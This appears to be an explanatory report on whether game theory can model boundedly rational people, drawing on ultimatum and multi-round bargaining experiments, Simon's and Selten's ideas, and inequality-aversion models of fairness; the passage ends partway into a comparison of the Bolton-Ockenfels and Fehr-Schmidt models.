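# Can game theory model people of limited rationality? The evidence from bargaining, negotiation and politics

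## What does strict economic rationality assume, and what does bounded rationality deny?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what others do. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general form in 1944, and economists and political scientists have since applied it to wage talks, auctions, elections and wars. Game theorists usually predict the behavior of players who calculate without error. Real people have limited time, information and ability to compute, and in the 1950s the American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for choice under those limits. Researchers have tested game theory on human subjects since about the same time, and much of their debate has been about a simple bargaining problem called the ultimatum game.

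### The ultimatum game

Ann has $10 to share with Ben, a stranger she will never meet again. She makes him one offer, which must be a multiple of ten cents. If Ben accepts, they divide the money as she proposed. If he rejects it, both get nothing. Both of them know all of this before they start. Ann is called the proposer and Ben the responder.

Suppose Ann and Ben each care only about their own money, neither makes mistakes, and Ann knows this about Ben. Economists solve such a game by backward induction: they work out the last move first and reason back to the start. Ben moves last. If Ann has offered $2, he can accept and have $2 or reject and have nothing, so he accepts. He would accept $1 or ten cents for the same reason, and only an offer of zero leaves him indifferent. Ann can predict this before she moves, and because she keeps the rest of the $10, she offers the smallest amount he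 will accept. That is ten cents if Ben would turn down zero, and zero if he would accept it. Either way, she keeps at least $9.90.

The ten-cent offer arises only because the players divide the dollar in coins. *Learning to Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) lets them split it as finely as they like, and the only solution is then an offer of nothing, which the responder accepts. If the responder rejected zero but accepted any positive sum, the proposer could improve on any positive offer by halving it, and so would have no best offer.

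Real responders often reject low offers. Whether that counts against game theory depends on what exactly went into the derivation.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as any situation in which at least one party can do as well as possible only by anticipating how others will respond. The parties are called players. A strategy is a plan with an action for every situation that could arise, so Ben's strategy contains an answer to each of the 101 offers Ann could make, although he will hear only one. Researchers often summarize a responder's strategy as a demand, the lowest offer the responder says is acceptable.

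A payoff is a number that represents how much a player likes an outcome. The player's utility function assigns these numbers, ranking outcomes by everything the player cares about. Often only the order of the numbers matters, but their size also matters when players have to weigh chances, such as a sure $5 against a gamble on $9. In the derivation above, the analyst chose to treat Ann's and Ben's dollars as their payoffs.

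A best response is the action that gives a player the most, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, who set out the idea in 1950, is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The ultimatum game has many. Suppose Ben plans to reject anything under $5, and Ann offers $5. Ann cannot gain by changing her offer, since a lower one would get her nothing and a higher one would leave her with less. Ben cannot gain by changing his plan, since he already gets the full $5 she offers. The equal split is therefore a Nash equilibrium even between two completely selfish players. The same argument works for any other figure from zero to $10, so the concept rules out none of the 101 possible divisions.

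In most of these equilibria, Ben's plan contains a threat he would not want to carry out. If Ann offered $2, a selfish Ben would take it, because the alternative is nothing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that remains one from every point in the game onward. This requirement rules out empty threats, so in the ultimatum game only the tiny offers found by backward induction remain. The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced the idea, and his work on it brought him the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, according to the University of Bonn's *Prof. em. Dr. Dr. h. c. mult. Reinhard Selten*.

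### Three assumptions under one name

In this report, strict economic rationality assumes that players are self-interested, optimise and have correct beliefs. Self-interested players care only about their own material gain. Players who optimise always choose the best action given their beliefs. Players with correct beliefs predict exactly what the others will do.

In *Testing game theory*, Weibull (2000) similarly separates the assumptions behind the prediction for the ultimatum game. In his simplified version, the proposer can offer only half of the money or a tenth of it, and the responder can refuse only the tenth. Early experimenters expected the proposer to offer a tenth and the responder to accept. For that to follow, the responder must prefer a tenth to nothing and act on that preference. The proposer must know both of these things, prefer nine tenths to half, and act on that preference.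 The assumptions about what the two people prefer amount to self-interest, the assumptions that they act on those preferences amount to optimisation, and the assumption about the proposer's knowledge is a case of correct beliefs.

Weibull argues that only some of this belongs to game theory. The mathematics requires players to have preferences over the ways the game can end, but it doesn't restrict what those preferences are. The small game can end in an equal split, an accepted tenth or a refused tenth. Each player can rank these outcomes in six strict orders, so one set of rules gives 36 different games. Suppose the responder likes the equal split best and would rather both get nothing than accept a tenth, while the proposer wants as much money as possible, as the textbook assumes. The proposer foresees the refusal and offers half. The equal split is then the subgame-perfect outcome, and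 observing it in an experiment would be evidence for the theory. Across all 36 games, the subgame-perfect outcome is the equal split in 18, an accepted tenth in nine and a refused tenth in nine.

The encyclopedia's entry makes the same point with two saints. One wants to feed the children of Calcutta, the other the children of Bogotá, and an aid agency asks each to nominate a city. The agency gives most if they name the same city, less if each names the other's, and least if each names her own. Whatever the other does, each saint does more for the children she wants to feed by naming their city, so both do this and the agency gives its smallest donation. Neither woman wants anything for herself, yet they face the same dilemma as two selfish prisoners tempted by the police to inform on each other.

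Self-interest enters only when someone applies the theory and specifies the payoffs. Money is a convenient choice because the experimenter can observe it. Optimisation and correct beliefs are harder to remove because they are part of the definition of equilibrium, which requires each player's strategy to be a best response to what the others actually do. Suppose that in the ultimatum game Ben will refuse anything under $3, but Ann believes he will accept any offer. She offers ten cents and gets nothing. Her offer followed logically from her belief, but the outcome is not an equilibrium because the belief was false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the economist Herbert Gintis, says that a player has no reason to play a Nash equilibrium strategy unless she expects the others to play theirs. In the ultimatum game Ann needs only a belief about how Ben will respond, but in games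 with more moves she may need beliefs about Ben's beliefs about her, and so on.

Nash suggested a much less demanding route to equilibrium in his doctoral thesis. In Weibull's account of it, members of large populations meet at random and play the same game again and again. They need not know much about the game or reason deeply about one another, because they go by what they have seen of past play. If their behaviour settles down, they have reached equilibrium through experience rather than deduction. But this reading explains little about initial play, when people face a game for the first time and have no results to learn from.

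### Simon and Selten on bounded rationality

Bounded rationality is purposeful choice by people with limited information, attention, time and computing ability. It conflicts with the assumptions that people optimise and hold correct beliefs, but not with the assumption that they are self-interested, since a person of limited reasoning power may be as greedy as anyone.

Simon (1976) distinguished two kinds of rationality in *From substantive to procedural rationality*. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits a person's goals under the conditions they face. For example, given food prices, an economist can compute the cheapest diet with enough protein and vitamins without knowing how the person who wants it thinks. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, so it depends on how well the person thinks, judged by what they can manage.

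Strict and bounded rationality give different advice when problems get large. For a travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities, the substantively rational choice is the best of some 60 million billion possible routes. He cannot check them all, so advice to choose the best one is no use to him, and he needs a workable method for finding a good one.

Simon called one such method satisficing. The chooser sets an aspiration level, a threshold for what is good enough, then looks at options one after another and takes the first that reaches it. A woman who decides to sell her house for $300,000 and accepts the first bid at or above that sum, without estimating what later bids might be, is satisficing. Simon drew his best evidence from chess, where studies found that expert players usually examine fewer than 100 lines of play before a move. They recognise familiar patterns,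 follow up a few promising continuations and stop when a move looks good enough.

Simon thought strategic situations made the problem worse. When a few firms share a market, the most profitable output for each depends on what the others produce, so a firm's goals and circumstances no longer determine a single rational choice. He concluded that game theory had offered only "a rigorous demonstration of how fundamental the difficulties really are". That is harsh, since the concept of equilibrium does address the problem, but it does so by assuming that each player's expectations of the others are correct. And where there are 101 equilibria, as between Ann and Ben before anyone rules out empty threats, the players still have to arrive at the same one.

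Many economists took a milder view of Simon's findings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, they treat a limited reasoner as an optimiser who also weighs the time and effort of searching and thinking, and who stops when more thought would take more effort than it is worth. Simon granted that the problem can be written that way, but finding the ideal moment to stop is itself a calculation, often a harder one than the original. He held that the question had changed from what the best choice is to how someone with a given mind can reach a reasonable one.

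Selten (1990), in *Some Remarks on Bounded Rationality*, went further and denied that boundedly rational people maximise utility, even approximately or in some modified form. He also argued that the limits are motivational as well as cognitive, since people act on routine and not on reasoning alone. If people optimised with small random errors, their choices would scatter around the best one and the standard prediction would be roughly right on average. When people follow some other procedure, their choices can all differ greatly from that prediction in the same direction.

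Selten proposed aspiration adaptation as such a procedure. In *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, Selten (2011) explained it with a firm that cares about both profit and market share. The manager has no formula for trading one off against the other, so she sets a target for each and ranks them by urgency. If both targets are within reach, she raises the more urgent one a step. If that is impossible, she tries the other. When she can raise neither, she stops and carries out the plan. Selten and his colleagues had participants run a simulated monopoly for 50 periods with only qualitative information about how it worked. Participants pursued several goals at once in 92% of cases, and the most successful earned more than 94% of the profit that exact calculation would have produced. The software favoured the theory by inviting participants to set goals and telling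 them which were feasible. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who do not optimise must do badly.

Bounded rationality also differs from irrationality. Simon noted that psychologists tend to reserve the word "irrational" for impulse without adequate thought. The chess player and the manager think hard, with a purpose, and use methods that suit the means they have. Some cases are closer to irrationality. In some experiments, people see a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols are X and 30% are O, and are paid for each correct guess about the next one. Always guessing X is right 70% of the time. Most people instead look for a pattern and guess X about 70% of the time, which makes them right in only 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The only exceptions Simon knew of were some well-known game theorists who had served as subjects. People who look for a pattern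 have a goal and a method, but the method is wrong for a random sequence.

### Locating the failure

When people do not play as predicted, any of the three assumptions may be wrong, and we can seldom tell which from their choices alone. A proposer who offers $5 may be generous, or she may be selfish and afraid of refusal. Suppose she thinks that Ben will certainly accept $5, has a 70% chance of accepting $3 and a 20% chance of accepting $1. Her expected earnings from these offers are $5.00, $4.90 and $1.80, so she would choose the equal split even if she cared only about her own money.

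Experiments can measure people's preferences and beliefs separately. In *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy (2024) asked subjects, with money at stake, how much they valued each possible outcome for themselves and their opponent, and what they expected the opponent to do. One of the games was the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take the larger share of a growing pot or to pass. Backward induction predicts that selfish players will take at the first chance. Many selfish subjects passed because they correctly expected that some opponents were altruists who would pass back. These subjects optimised and held accurate beliefs, but the assumption that everyone is selfish was wrong. When Healy changed the payoffs so that whoever took got nearly everything and the pot grew more slowly, most games ended at the first move.

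The results were different in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. About half of the subjects who cooperated were doing what was best by their own stated values and expectations. Many of the rest cooperated even though they had reported preferring the outcomes of defecting. Healy counts this as a failure of optimisation but suggests that these people may value the act of cooperating itself, which a measure of preferences over money cannot detect. So even with this much measurement, whether a choice counts as a mistake or as the result of an unusual preference depends on what the experimenter allows preferences to be about.

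Different models relax different assumptions. *Epistemics in the Lab* (Healy, 2015) matches unselfish preferences with models in which people dislike unequal payoffs, wrong beliefs with models in which people reason only a few steps ahead, and imperfect best responses with models in which people make mistakes. Explaining play in a single game may require relaxing more than one assumption. *Testing subgame perfection apart from fairness in ultimatum games* (Andreoni and Blanchard, 2006) reports an experiment designed to remove any influence of fairness from the ultimatum game. It attributes about half of the departures from subgame-perfect play after ten rounds to fairness and the rest to imperfect learning.

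## What do people do when they bargain over money in the laboratory?

In September 1977 the organisers of a workshop offered money for experiments to Werner Güth, a German economist who had just become a professor at Cologne. He took 1,000 marks and used part of it to study how people play the ultimatum game. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, recall that bargaining experiments of the time usually sat people face to face and let them talk freely, so looks, charm or already knowing each other could affect the deal. Güth wanted to exclude such influences as far as he could, and a single take-it-or-leave-it offer was the simplest bargaining problem available.

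### The first experiment and its successors

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports an experiment with 21 pairs of players. In each pair, a proposer offered a responder a share of a sum between 4 and 10 marks. If both players were selfish and reasoned by backward induction, the proposer would offer almost nothing. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, every proposer offered more than one mark. The average offer was 37% of the sum, and seven of the 21 proposers offered exactly half. When the players played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and only two proposers offered half. Responders rejected five of these 21 offers.

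Later experiments with more repetition moved away from the equilibrium, although the second week's results could be read as the start of a slow drift towards it. Güth and Kocher report a meta-analysis by Cooper and Dutcher in which responders became less willing to accept low offers as they gained experience. In another experiment, participants played 100 rounds, each against a randomly chosen stranger. Proposers soon settled on offering an equal share, and responders settled on demanding one.

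Güth and Kocher think the rejections are a bigger problem for the standard theory than the equal splits are. Even a selfish proposer may offer half for fear of a refusal, but a responder who turns down three marks has no later move to consider and gives up the money for certain. They also do not believe that these rejections are simply mistakes. If people made mistakes more often when the mistakes cost less, they would reject small offers more often than large ones, as they do, but they would reject substantial offers much less often than they do.

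The results of ultimatum games are very stable across thousands of games. Proposers offer 40–50% of the sum on average, and responders almost always accept such offers. The acceptance rate falls as offers shrink and is close to zero for offers below 20%. A few responders also reject the rare offers of more than half. Falk pools 875 games from experiments in several countries. Proposers offered between 40% and 50% in 71% of these games, and less than 20% in fewer than 4% of them.

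How often players split the money equally depends on how they got their roles. Normally the players have done nothing to earn the money, and chance decides who proposes. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles, participants paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder. Hardly anyone then split the money equally, and responders got about a third. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues gave the proposer's role to whoever had scored better in a quiz, which also made equal splits less common. But the proposers who had bought their role still offered much more than the minimum.

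### What a selfish proposer should offer

Before making an offer to a real person, Ann, who cares only about money, should look at how often real people refuse. Levine's *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* gives the figures for American participants who divided $10 in a 1991 experiment by Alvin Roth and colleagues. The figures come from the tenth round, after everyone had played nine others, so inexperience does not explain them.

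| Offer | Offers made | Share rejected | Proposer's expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 13 | 0% | $5.00 |
| $4.00 to $4.75 | 11 | 27% | at most $4.36 |
| $3.00 or less | 3 | 66% | at most $3.33 |

The last column multiplies what the proposer keeps by the chance that the responder accepts. An offer of $4 leaves her $6, and eight responders in eleven accepted offers of about that size, so she can expect $4.36. The lowest row shows the most favourable case for her, in which a third of responders would accept an offer of nothing, but even then she does worse than with an equal split.

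The sample is tiny, with only three offers in the bottom row, but we can calculate how often responders must accept a low offer for it to beat the certain $5. An offer of $4 leaves the proposer $6, so it must succeed more than 83% of the time (5/6 ≈ 0.83). An offer of $3 must succeed about 71% of the time. The textbook offer of ten cents needs just over 50%, but responders in the experiments almost never accept such offers. If one in fifty did, the proposer would earn about 20 cents a game on average.

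Across the literature, Güth and Kocher find that either the equal split or an offer of about 40% earns proposers the most money. The 40% offer earns more if over five in six responders in a given group accept it. So proposers' behaviour, taken by itself, is close to what we would expect from self-interested people who optimise and hold correct beliefs. Responders, however, clearly violate the assumption of self-interest. Güth and Kocher add that some participants do work through the backward induction and make the tiny offer it implies, but more often than not they end up with no agreement.

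### Larger sums

A few dollars may be too little to make people act on their financial interest. Someone who turns down $2 out of annoyance might accept $20, so experimenters in the 1990s raised the sums. Hoffman and colleagues compared games over $10 and $100 in the United States and found that the amount at stake had no clear effect on the share that proposers offered. Some responders turned down as much as $30. Lisa Cameron ran games over about $2.50, $20 and $100 in Indonesia, where a research grant goes further. Output per person there was $670 a year, so the largest sum was nearly two months' worth. According to Falk, offers came closer to an equal split as the sum grew, and responders were no more willing to accept a given share. When Cameron's participants played for imaginary money instead of real money, proposers offered less and responders rejected more.

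Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth found that offers in Slovakia changed a little more when they multiplied the sum by 25, from 60 to 1,500 crowns. The share of proposers who offered less than a quarter of the sum rose from 0.4% to 8%, but 69% of offers were still between 40% and 50%.

The experiments are better evidence about proposers than about responders. Few proposers make low offers when $100 is at stake, so we rarely see whether responders would refuse one. In Hoffman's $100 games, one of 27 proposers offered less than a fifth, and in Cameron's, two of 37 did. Three cases are too few to show whether people would still refuse a tenth of a really large sum.

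### Other societies

The Roth experiment took place in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo, and was designed to avoid the usual problems with such comparisons. Translators put the instructions into each language and back again, participants bargained in an artificial currency so that round numbers in dollars or yen would not attract them, and the sums had the same purchasing power everywhere. In the first round, the most common offer in all four cities was half. By the tenth, it was still half in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, but 40% in Jerusalem and 40% or 45% in Tokyo. Responders in Jerusalem were the most willing to accept any given offer, followed by those in Tokyo. Proposers seem to have learned how little local responders would accept, though their offers did not come near the minimum in any city.

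All of these participants lived in modern economies, and most were students. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and a team of economists and anthropologists ran the ultimatum game in small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers on several continents. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara of Indonesia. A selection from Falk's table of their results shows that responders' behavior varied at least as much as the offers.

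| Group | Average offer | Offers rejected | Offers of a fifth or less rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza, small camp (Tanzania) | 27% | 8 of 29 | 5 of 16 |
| Hadza, big camp (Tanzania) | 40% | 5 of 26 | 4 of 5 |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 2 of 56 | none made |

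Among the Machiguenga, a selfish proposer would have been right to offer little. If nine responders in ten accept an offer of a fifth, the proposer keeps 72% of the money on average, far more than with an equal split. In the Hadza's big camp, the same offer would have left the proposer with 16%, because four responders out of five refused. The Gnau rejected seven offers of more than a fifth, which neither self-interest nor the habits of American students would lead one to expect. The Tsimané accepted everything, yet their proposers gave away 37% on average. Fear of refusal can't easily explain that, unless the proposers misjudged their neighbours.

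Few people took part in each group, and villagers may see a visit from a researcher with cash as something very different from an economics experiment. Still, no group in the study behaved as the selfish model predicts, and the variation suggests that people bring local expectations about sharing into the game. It is harder to say which features of a culture matter. Güth and Kocher cite a meta-analysis by Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues of 75 results from 37 papers, in which the well-known classifications of cultures did not explain the differences.

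### Bargaining over several rounds

In real bargaining, people who dislike an offer can usually make a counter-offer, and both sides lose something by delay. Economists imitate this with a sum that shrinks each time someone rejects an offer. In 1985 Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton used such a game to defend the theory against Güth's result. Two players had 100 pence to divide. If the second player rejected the first player's offer, she could make her own, but only 25 pence remained. If the first player rejected that offer, both got nothing.

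By backward induction, the second player would offer a penny in the second round and keep 24. So she accepts anything over 24 pence in the first round, and the first player should offer 25 and keep 75.

On the first play, the most common offer was 50 pence, and responders rejected 15% of offers. When the responders then became first movers, the most common offer dropped to 25 pence, the equilibrium offer. Binmore and his colleagues concluded that a little experience of the other side's position was enough to make people play as game theory predicts, but they did not extend this conclusion to the one-round ultimatum game.

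Falk lists several reasons for doubt. The instructions told participants, in capital letters, that they would be "doing us a favour" if they simply maximised their winnings. Participants also swapped roles, so each had a turn in the better position, which may have made it easier to exploit that position. And a 75:25 division is much less shocking than 99:1, so participants may have played the equilibrium because they found it tolerable.

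Güth and Tietz tested that suspicion with games that had extreme equilibria. In one version a refusal shrank the sum to a tenth, so in equilibrium the second player should get about 10%. In the other a refusal left nine tenths, so the second player should get about 90%. First movers offered 24% on average in the first version and 30% in the second. When the players swapped roles and faced new opponents, the averages rose to 33% and 41%. Experience moved offers towards the equal split in both versions, which was away from the equilibrium in the first and towards it in the second. Even the second change is hard to attribute to backward induction, because the average offer was still far below 90%.

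Ochs and Roth's *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining* (1989) then tested the theory's predictions about how offers change with the cost of delay. In its two-round games over $30, delay could cost the two players different amounts. Suppose a refusal cuts the value of each dollar to 40 cents for the second player. In round two she could keep nearly everything, which would be worth $12 to her, so the first mover must offer her $12 in round one. The first mover's own loss from delay shouldn't matter, because he would get next to nothing in round two anyway.

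When both players' money fell to 40% of its value, offers converged on the predicted $12. When the first mover's money fell only to 60% and the second player's still fell to 40%, the average offer was statistically indistinguishable from $15, an equal split. In theory this change should not have affected offers, so the match in the first version may have been luck. When the second player's money kept 60% of its value, the equilibrium offer was $18, which gives her the larger share, but first movers still claimed an advantage. Zwick and Mak's review of experiments with alternating offers describes the same mixture across the field, where behaviour often departs from the theory and sometimes comes close to it.

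The second players' refusals were the hardest result to explain by self-interest. Suppose the first player offers $10 of the $30 to a second player whose money will fall to 40% of its value if she refuses. She refuses and proposes an equal split. Her $15 would now be worth only $6, less than the $10 she turned down. No one who cares only about money would do this, whatever she believes about the other player, because she is worse off even if he accepts. Ochs and Roth found that most refusals were followed by a counter-offer of this kind, and they found the same pattern in data from earlier experiments. The figures below are Falk's, and the 1988 experiment by Janet Neelin and colleagues is one of those earlier studies.

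| Experiment | Games | First offers rejected | Rejections followed by a request for less than the player had refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binmore and colleagues | 81 | 15% | 75% |
| Neelin and colleagues | 165 | 14% | 65% |
| Ochs and Roth | 760 | 16% | 81% |

In Ochs and Roth's data, bargainers gave up money roughly a hundred times to make a less profitable proposal. Ochs and Roth concluded that money earnings did not measure what the bargainers were trying to maximise. The Binmore row also matters, because those data were supposed to show that the standard prediction was right after all.

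Bargaining games with very different equilibria can end in almost the same, nearly equal division. *Early or Late Conflict Settlement in a Variety of Games* (Anderhub, Güth and Marchand, 2002) reports an experiment in which 70 participants in Berlin, mostly students of economics or business, each played 48 three-round games. In one game the sum grew from 10 to 20 to 30 marks and the first player made the last offer, so in equilibrium he waits for the third round and takes 29 of the 30 marks. Players did wait, and nearly always agreed once the sum was at its largest. But by the third time through the games, the first players earned 49% of that sum on average and the second players 43%, with the rest lost to failed agreements. When the sum shrank from 30 to 20 to 10 marks, the equilibrium was 19 marks to 11, and the actual shares were 49% and 45%. The participants anticipated how the sum would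 change and responded sensibly, but they did not turn the order of moves into bargaining power.

### Watching people look ahead

In a game of several rounds, the first mover may offer close to half because he cares about fairness or expects the other player to, or because he never worked out what the later rounds are worth. The two explanations predict similar offers, so Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, recorded what people looked at before they chose.

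They used a three-round game that Camerer and Johnson (1993) had set out in *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*. The players have $5.00 to divide in the first round, $2.50 in the second and $1.25 in the third. The first player makes the offers in rounds one and three, the second player in round two. If they haven't agreed by the end, both get nothing. Leaving aside odd pennies, a selfish player who reasons backwards gets the following:

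- In round three the first player can offer almost nothing and keep $1.25.
- In round two the second player must therefore offer him $1.25 of the $2.50, or he will refuse and wait. She keeps the other $1.25.
- In round one the first player must offer her that $1.25. He keeps $3.75.

The answer depends on the second and third sums. The first sum makes no difference as long as it is large enough.

An equally selfish player who looks only one round ahead treats round two as the end of the game. He sees that the second player could keep nearly all of the $2.50 available then, so he offers her $2.50 at once, exactly half of the $5.00. An observer would attribute the offer to a sense of fairness, though he made it because he didn't look further ahead.

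The computer hid the three sums behind boxes on the screen. A box opened when the participant moved the cursor onto it and closed when the cursor left, so people could see only one sum at a time. They could look as often as they liked but could not take notes. The sums varied slightly from game to game, so remembering the last game did not help. The software logged every look and how long it lasted. According to Crawford (2006), in *Look-ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul*, somebody doing the backward induction should open the third box first, then go back and forth between the third and the second, and only then turn to the first.

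Participants did nearly the opposite. They spent 60–75% of their looking time on the first sum, 20–30% on the second and 5–10% on the third, and they mostly moved forwards through the boxes. Some never opened the last box. Crawford points out that such people cannot be making equilibrium choices for the reasons the theory gives, even if one of their offers matches the equilibrium. Participants who looked more at the later sums, or moved backwards more often, had a weak tendency to make and accept offers closer to the equilibrium.

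The average offer was $2.11, while the equilibrium offer was $1.25. The experimenters had other participants play the same games against a computer to find out how much of this gap came from fairness. They told these participants that the computer would play like a rational, self-interested person. People have no reason to be kind to a program, or to fear that it will refuse $1.25 out of resentment. If fairness, or worry about other people's sense of fairness, explained the whole gap, offers should have fallen to $1.25, but they fell only to $1.84.

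After four games, the experimenters taught the participants how backward induction works, without telling them which boxes to open. The participants then continued playing against the computer. Their average offer was $1.22, and they now opened the boxes in roughly backward order. This supports the interpretation of the earlier records, because it shows that people who reason backwards also open the boxes in that order.

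Of the total gap of 86 cents, replacing the human opponent removed 27 cents and instruction removed the other 59, about 70%. In an earlier version of the paper, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (1998) conclude that limited computation caused most of the departure from equilibrium and fairness some of it. Crawford (2015), in *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*, reads the evidence as closer to half and half. The exact division shouldn't carry much weight. Facing a computer removes participants' uncertainty about what the opponent will do as well as any concern for him, so the 27 cents may not be all fairness. Some participants may also have felt that they were taking money from the experimenters, in which case playing a computer may not have removed all concern for fairness. And instruction in backward induction, like Binmore's capital letters, can suggest to participants what the experimenters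 hope to see.

The result is a bigger problem for explanations that rely on fairness alone. Theories in which players dislike unequal shares or repay unkindness, but still reason perfectly, predict equilibrium offers to computers. But offers to computers were only a little lower than offers to people. According to Crawford, some participants treated the first round as if it were an ordinary ultimatum game, some looked one round ahead, and some looked two rounds ahead, as the equilibrium requires.

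Knowing how to reason backwards isn't enough to work out what to offer, though. When participants who had received the instruction bargained with others who had not, offers ended up about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11. A trained player should offer an untrained one more than $1.25 for the same reason that Ann should offer Ben more than ten cents.

In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022) studied more than 40 years of the American television game show *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants compete one after another in a game called the Showcase Showdown. Fairness has very little role in this game because nobody divides anything or accepts an offer. Backward induction gives the best strategy, but contestants did not reliably find it even with large prizes at stake, although their choices improved over the decades.

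## Do people reject low offers because they care about fairness?

Limited foresight can't explain why someone turns down $2 in the ultimatum game, because the game ends with the responder's choice. A wish to maximize the two players' combined money might explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can't explain rejections either. Güth and Kocher point out that rejecting an offer makes both players poorer, so a responder who does it must want something else.

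People may reject low offers because they want a fair division. In the 1990s several economists kept the assumptions that people optimise and hold correct beliefs, but replaced self-interest with social preferences, meaning that people care about others' payoffs or intentions as well as their own gain.

### A price on inequality

The most widely used model comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, economists at Zurich and Munich, assumed that some people are selfish and that others dislike unequal outcomes. In a game between two players, player i receives x_i, the other player receives x_j, and player i's utility is

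U_i = x_i − α_i · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i · max(x_i − x_j, 0)

The term "max(…, 0)" equals the difference when it is positive and zero otherwise, so at most one of the two penalties applies. α measures how much it hurts to be behind, and β how much it hurts to be ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, and that β lies between zero and one. Someone with a β of 0.5 doesn't mind whether she keeps a dollar or gives it to a poorer player. Someone with a β of one would be willing to throw away a dollar to shrink her lead, which they considered implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will give up a dollar if this costs the other player at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is $2 when α is 1 and $1.25 when α is 4.

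Suppose Ben has an α of 1 and Ann offers him $2 of the $10. If he accepts, he has $2 but is $6 behind Ann, so his utility is 2 − 6 = −4. If he rejects, both get nothing and his utility is zero, so he maximises his utility by rejecting. An offer of $4 would leave him only $2 behind, and accepting it would give him a utility of 4 − 2 = 2, so he would accept.

The same calculation gives the demand of any responder. Let the sum be 1 and the offer be s, with s less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s, so the responder accepts if

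s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which means s(1 + 2α) ≥ α, or s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

With an α of 0.5, the lowest acceptable share is 0.5/2, or 25%. With an α of 1, it is 1/3, or 33%. The share rises with α but never reaches half, so the model can account for the rejection of any offer below half, but not for the few responders who reject more than half.

The formula also implies that a responder demands the same share of any sum. *Blaming the Messenger* (Eckel and Gintis, 2009) describes an experiment by Munier and Zaharia that comes close to testing this. French and Romanian participants played first for about $7 and then for 50 times as much. The average demand fell from 34–35% to 28–30% in France, and from 16–20% to 11–15% in Romania. These changes are small for such an increase, though they go in the direction one would expect if people insist less on fairness when it costs them more money. The difference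 between the countries is larger. In the small game, the average French demand corresponds to an α of about 1.1, and the average Romanian demand to about 0.3.

Proposers in the model also differ. A proposer with a β above 0.5 offers half because she prefers to. One with a lower β wants to keep more, but she doesn't know which kind of responder she faces. Fehr and Schmidt assumed four kinds, in proportions that fit the known results of ultimatum games. The last column of the table shows what a purely selfish proposer would earn on average, out of $10, by offering what each kind demands.

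| Responder's α | Lowest acceptable share | Assumed proportion of responders | Selfish proposer's average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% | $3.00 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 30% | $4.50 |
| 1 | 33% | 30% | $6.00 |
| 4 | 44% | 10% | $5.56 |

A selfish proposer should therefore offer a third. A proposer with a β of 0.25 should offer 44%, because the smaller lead bothers her less. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have a β of zero, 30% a β of 0.25 and 40% a β of 0.6. These assumptions reproduce the usual spread of offers.

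Fehr and Schmidt chose the numbers in their model to fit results from the ultimatum game, so that game can't test the model. They tested it on games where people behave very differently. When Alvin Roth and his colleagues ran the ultimatum game in four countries, they also ran a market in which nine proposers made offers to a single responder, who could accept only the highest. Within five or six rounds, the responder was getting almost everything in all four countries. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts this however much the proposers dislike inequality. A proposer who holds out for a fair division loses to a higher bidder and ends up with nothing while others get more, so he does better by making the winning offer himself.

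The model also fits a market with one proposer and five competing responders. By the fifth and last round, 71% of responders were willing to accept nothing. If even one responder doesn't mind getting less than others, the rest can't punish a low offer by refusing it. If 30% of people are like that, a group of five contains at least one of them 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). The model was appealing because it explained how the same population could look fair in one game and greedy in another without any change in its tastes.

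### Outcomes or intentions

At about the same time, Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed a similar theory in *ERC* (2000), in which people care about their own payoff and their relative standing, measured by their share of the total. With two players this works much like Fehr and Schmidt's model, but with three the models' predictions can differ. Suppose Ann has $5, and the other two players have either $5 each or $0 and $10. Her share is a third in both cases, so in Bolton and Ockenfels's theory she is equally content. In Fehr and Schmidt's model she compares herself with each of the other players, so in the second case she dislikes being behind one and ahead of the other.

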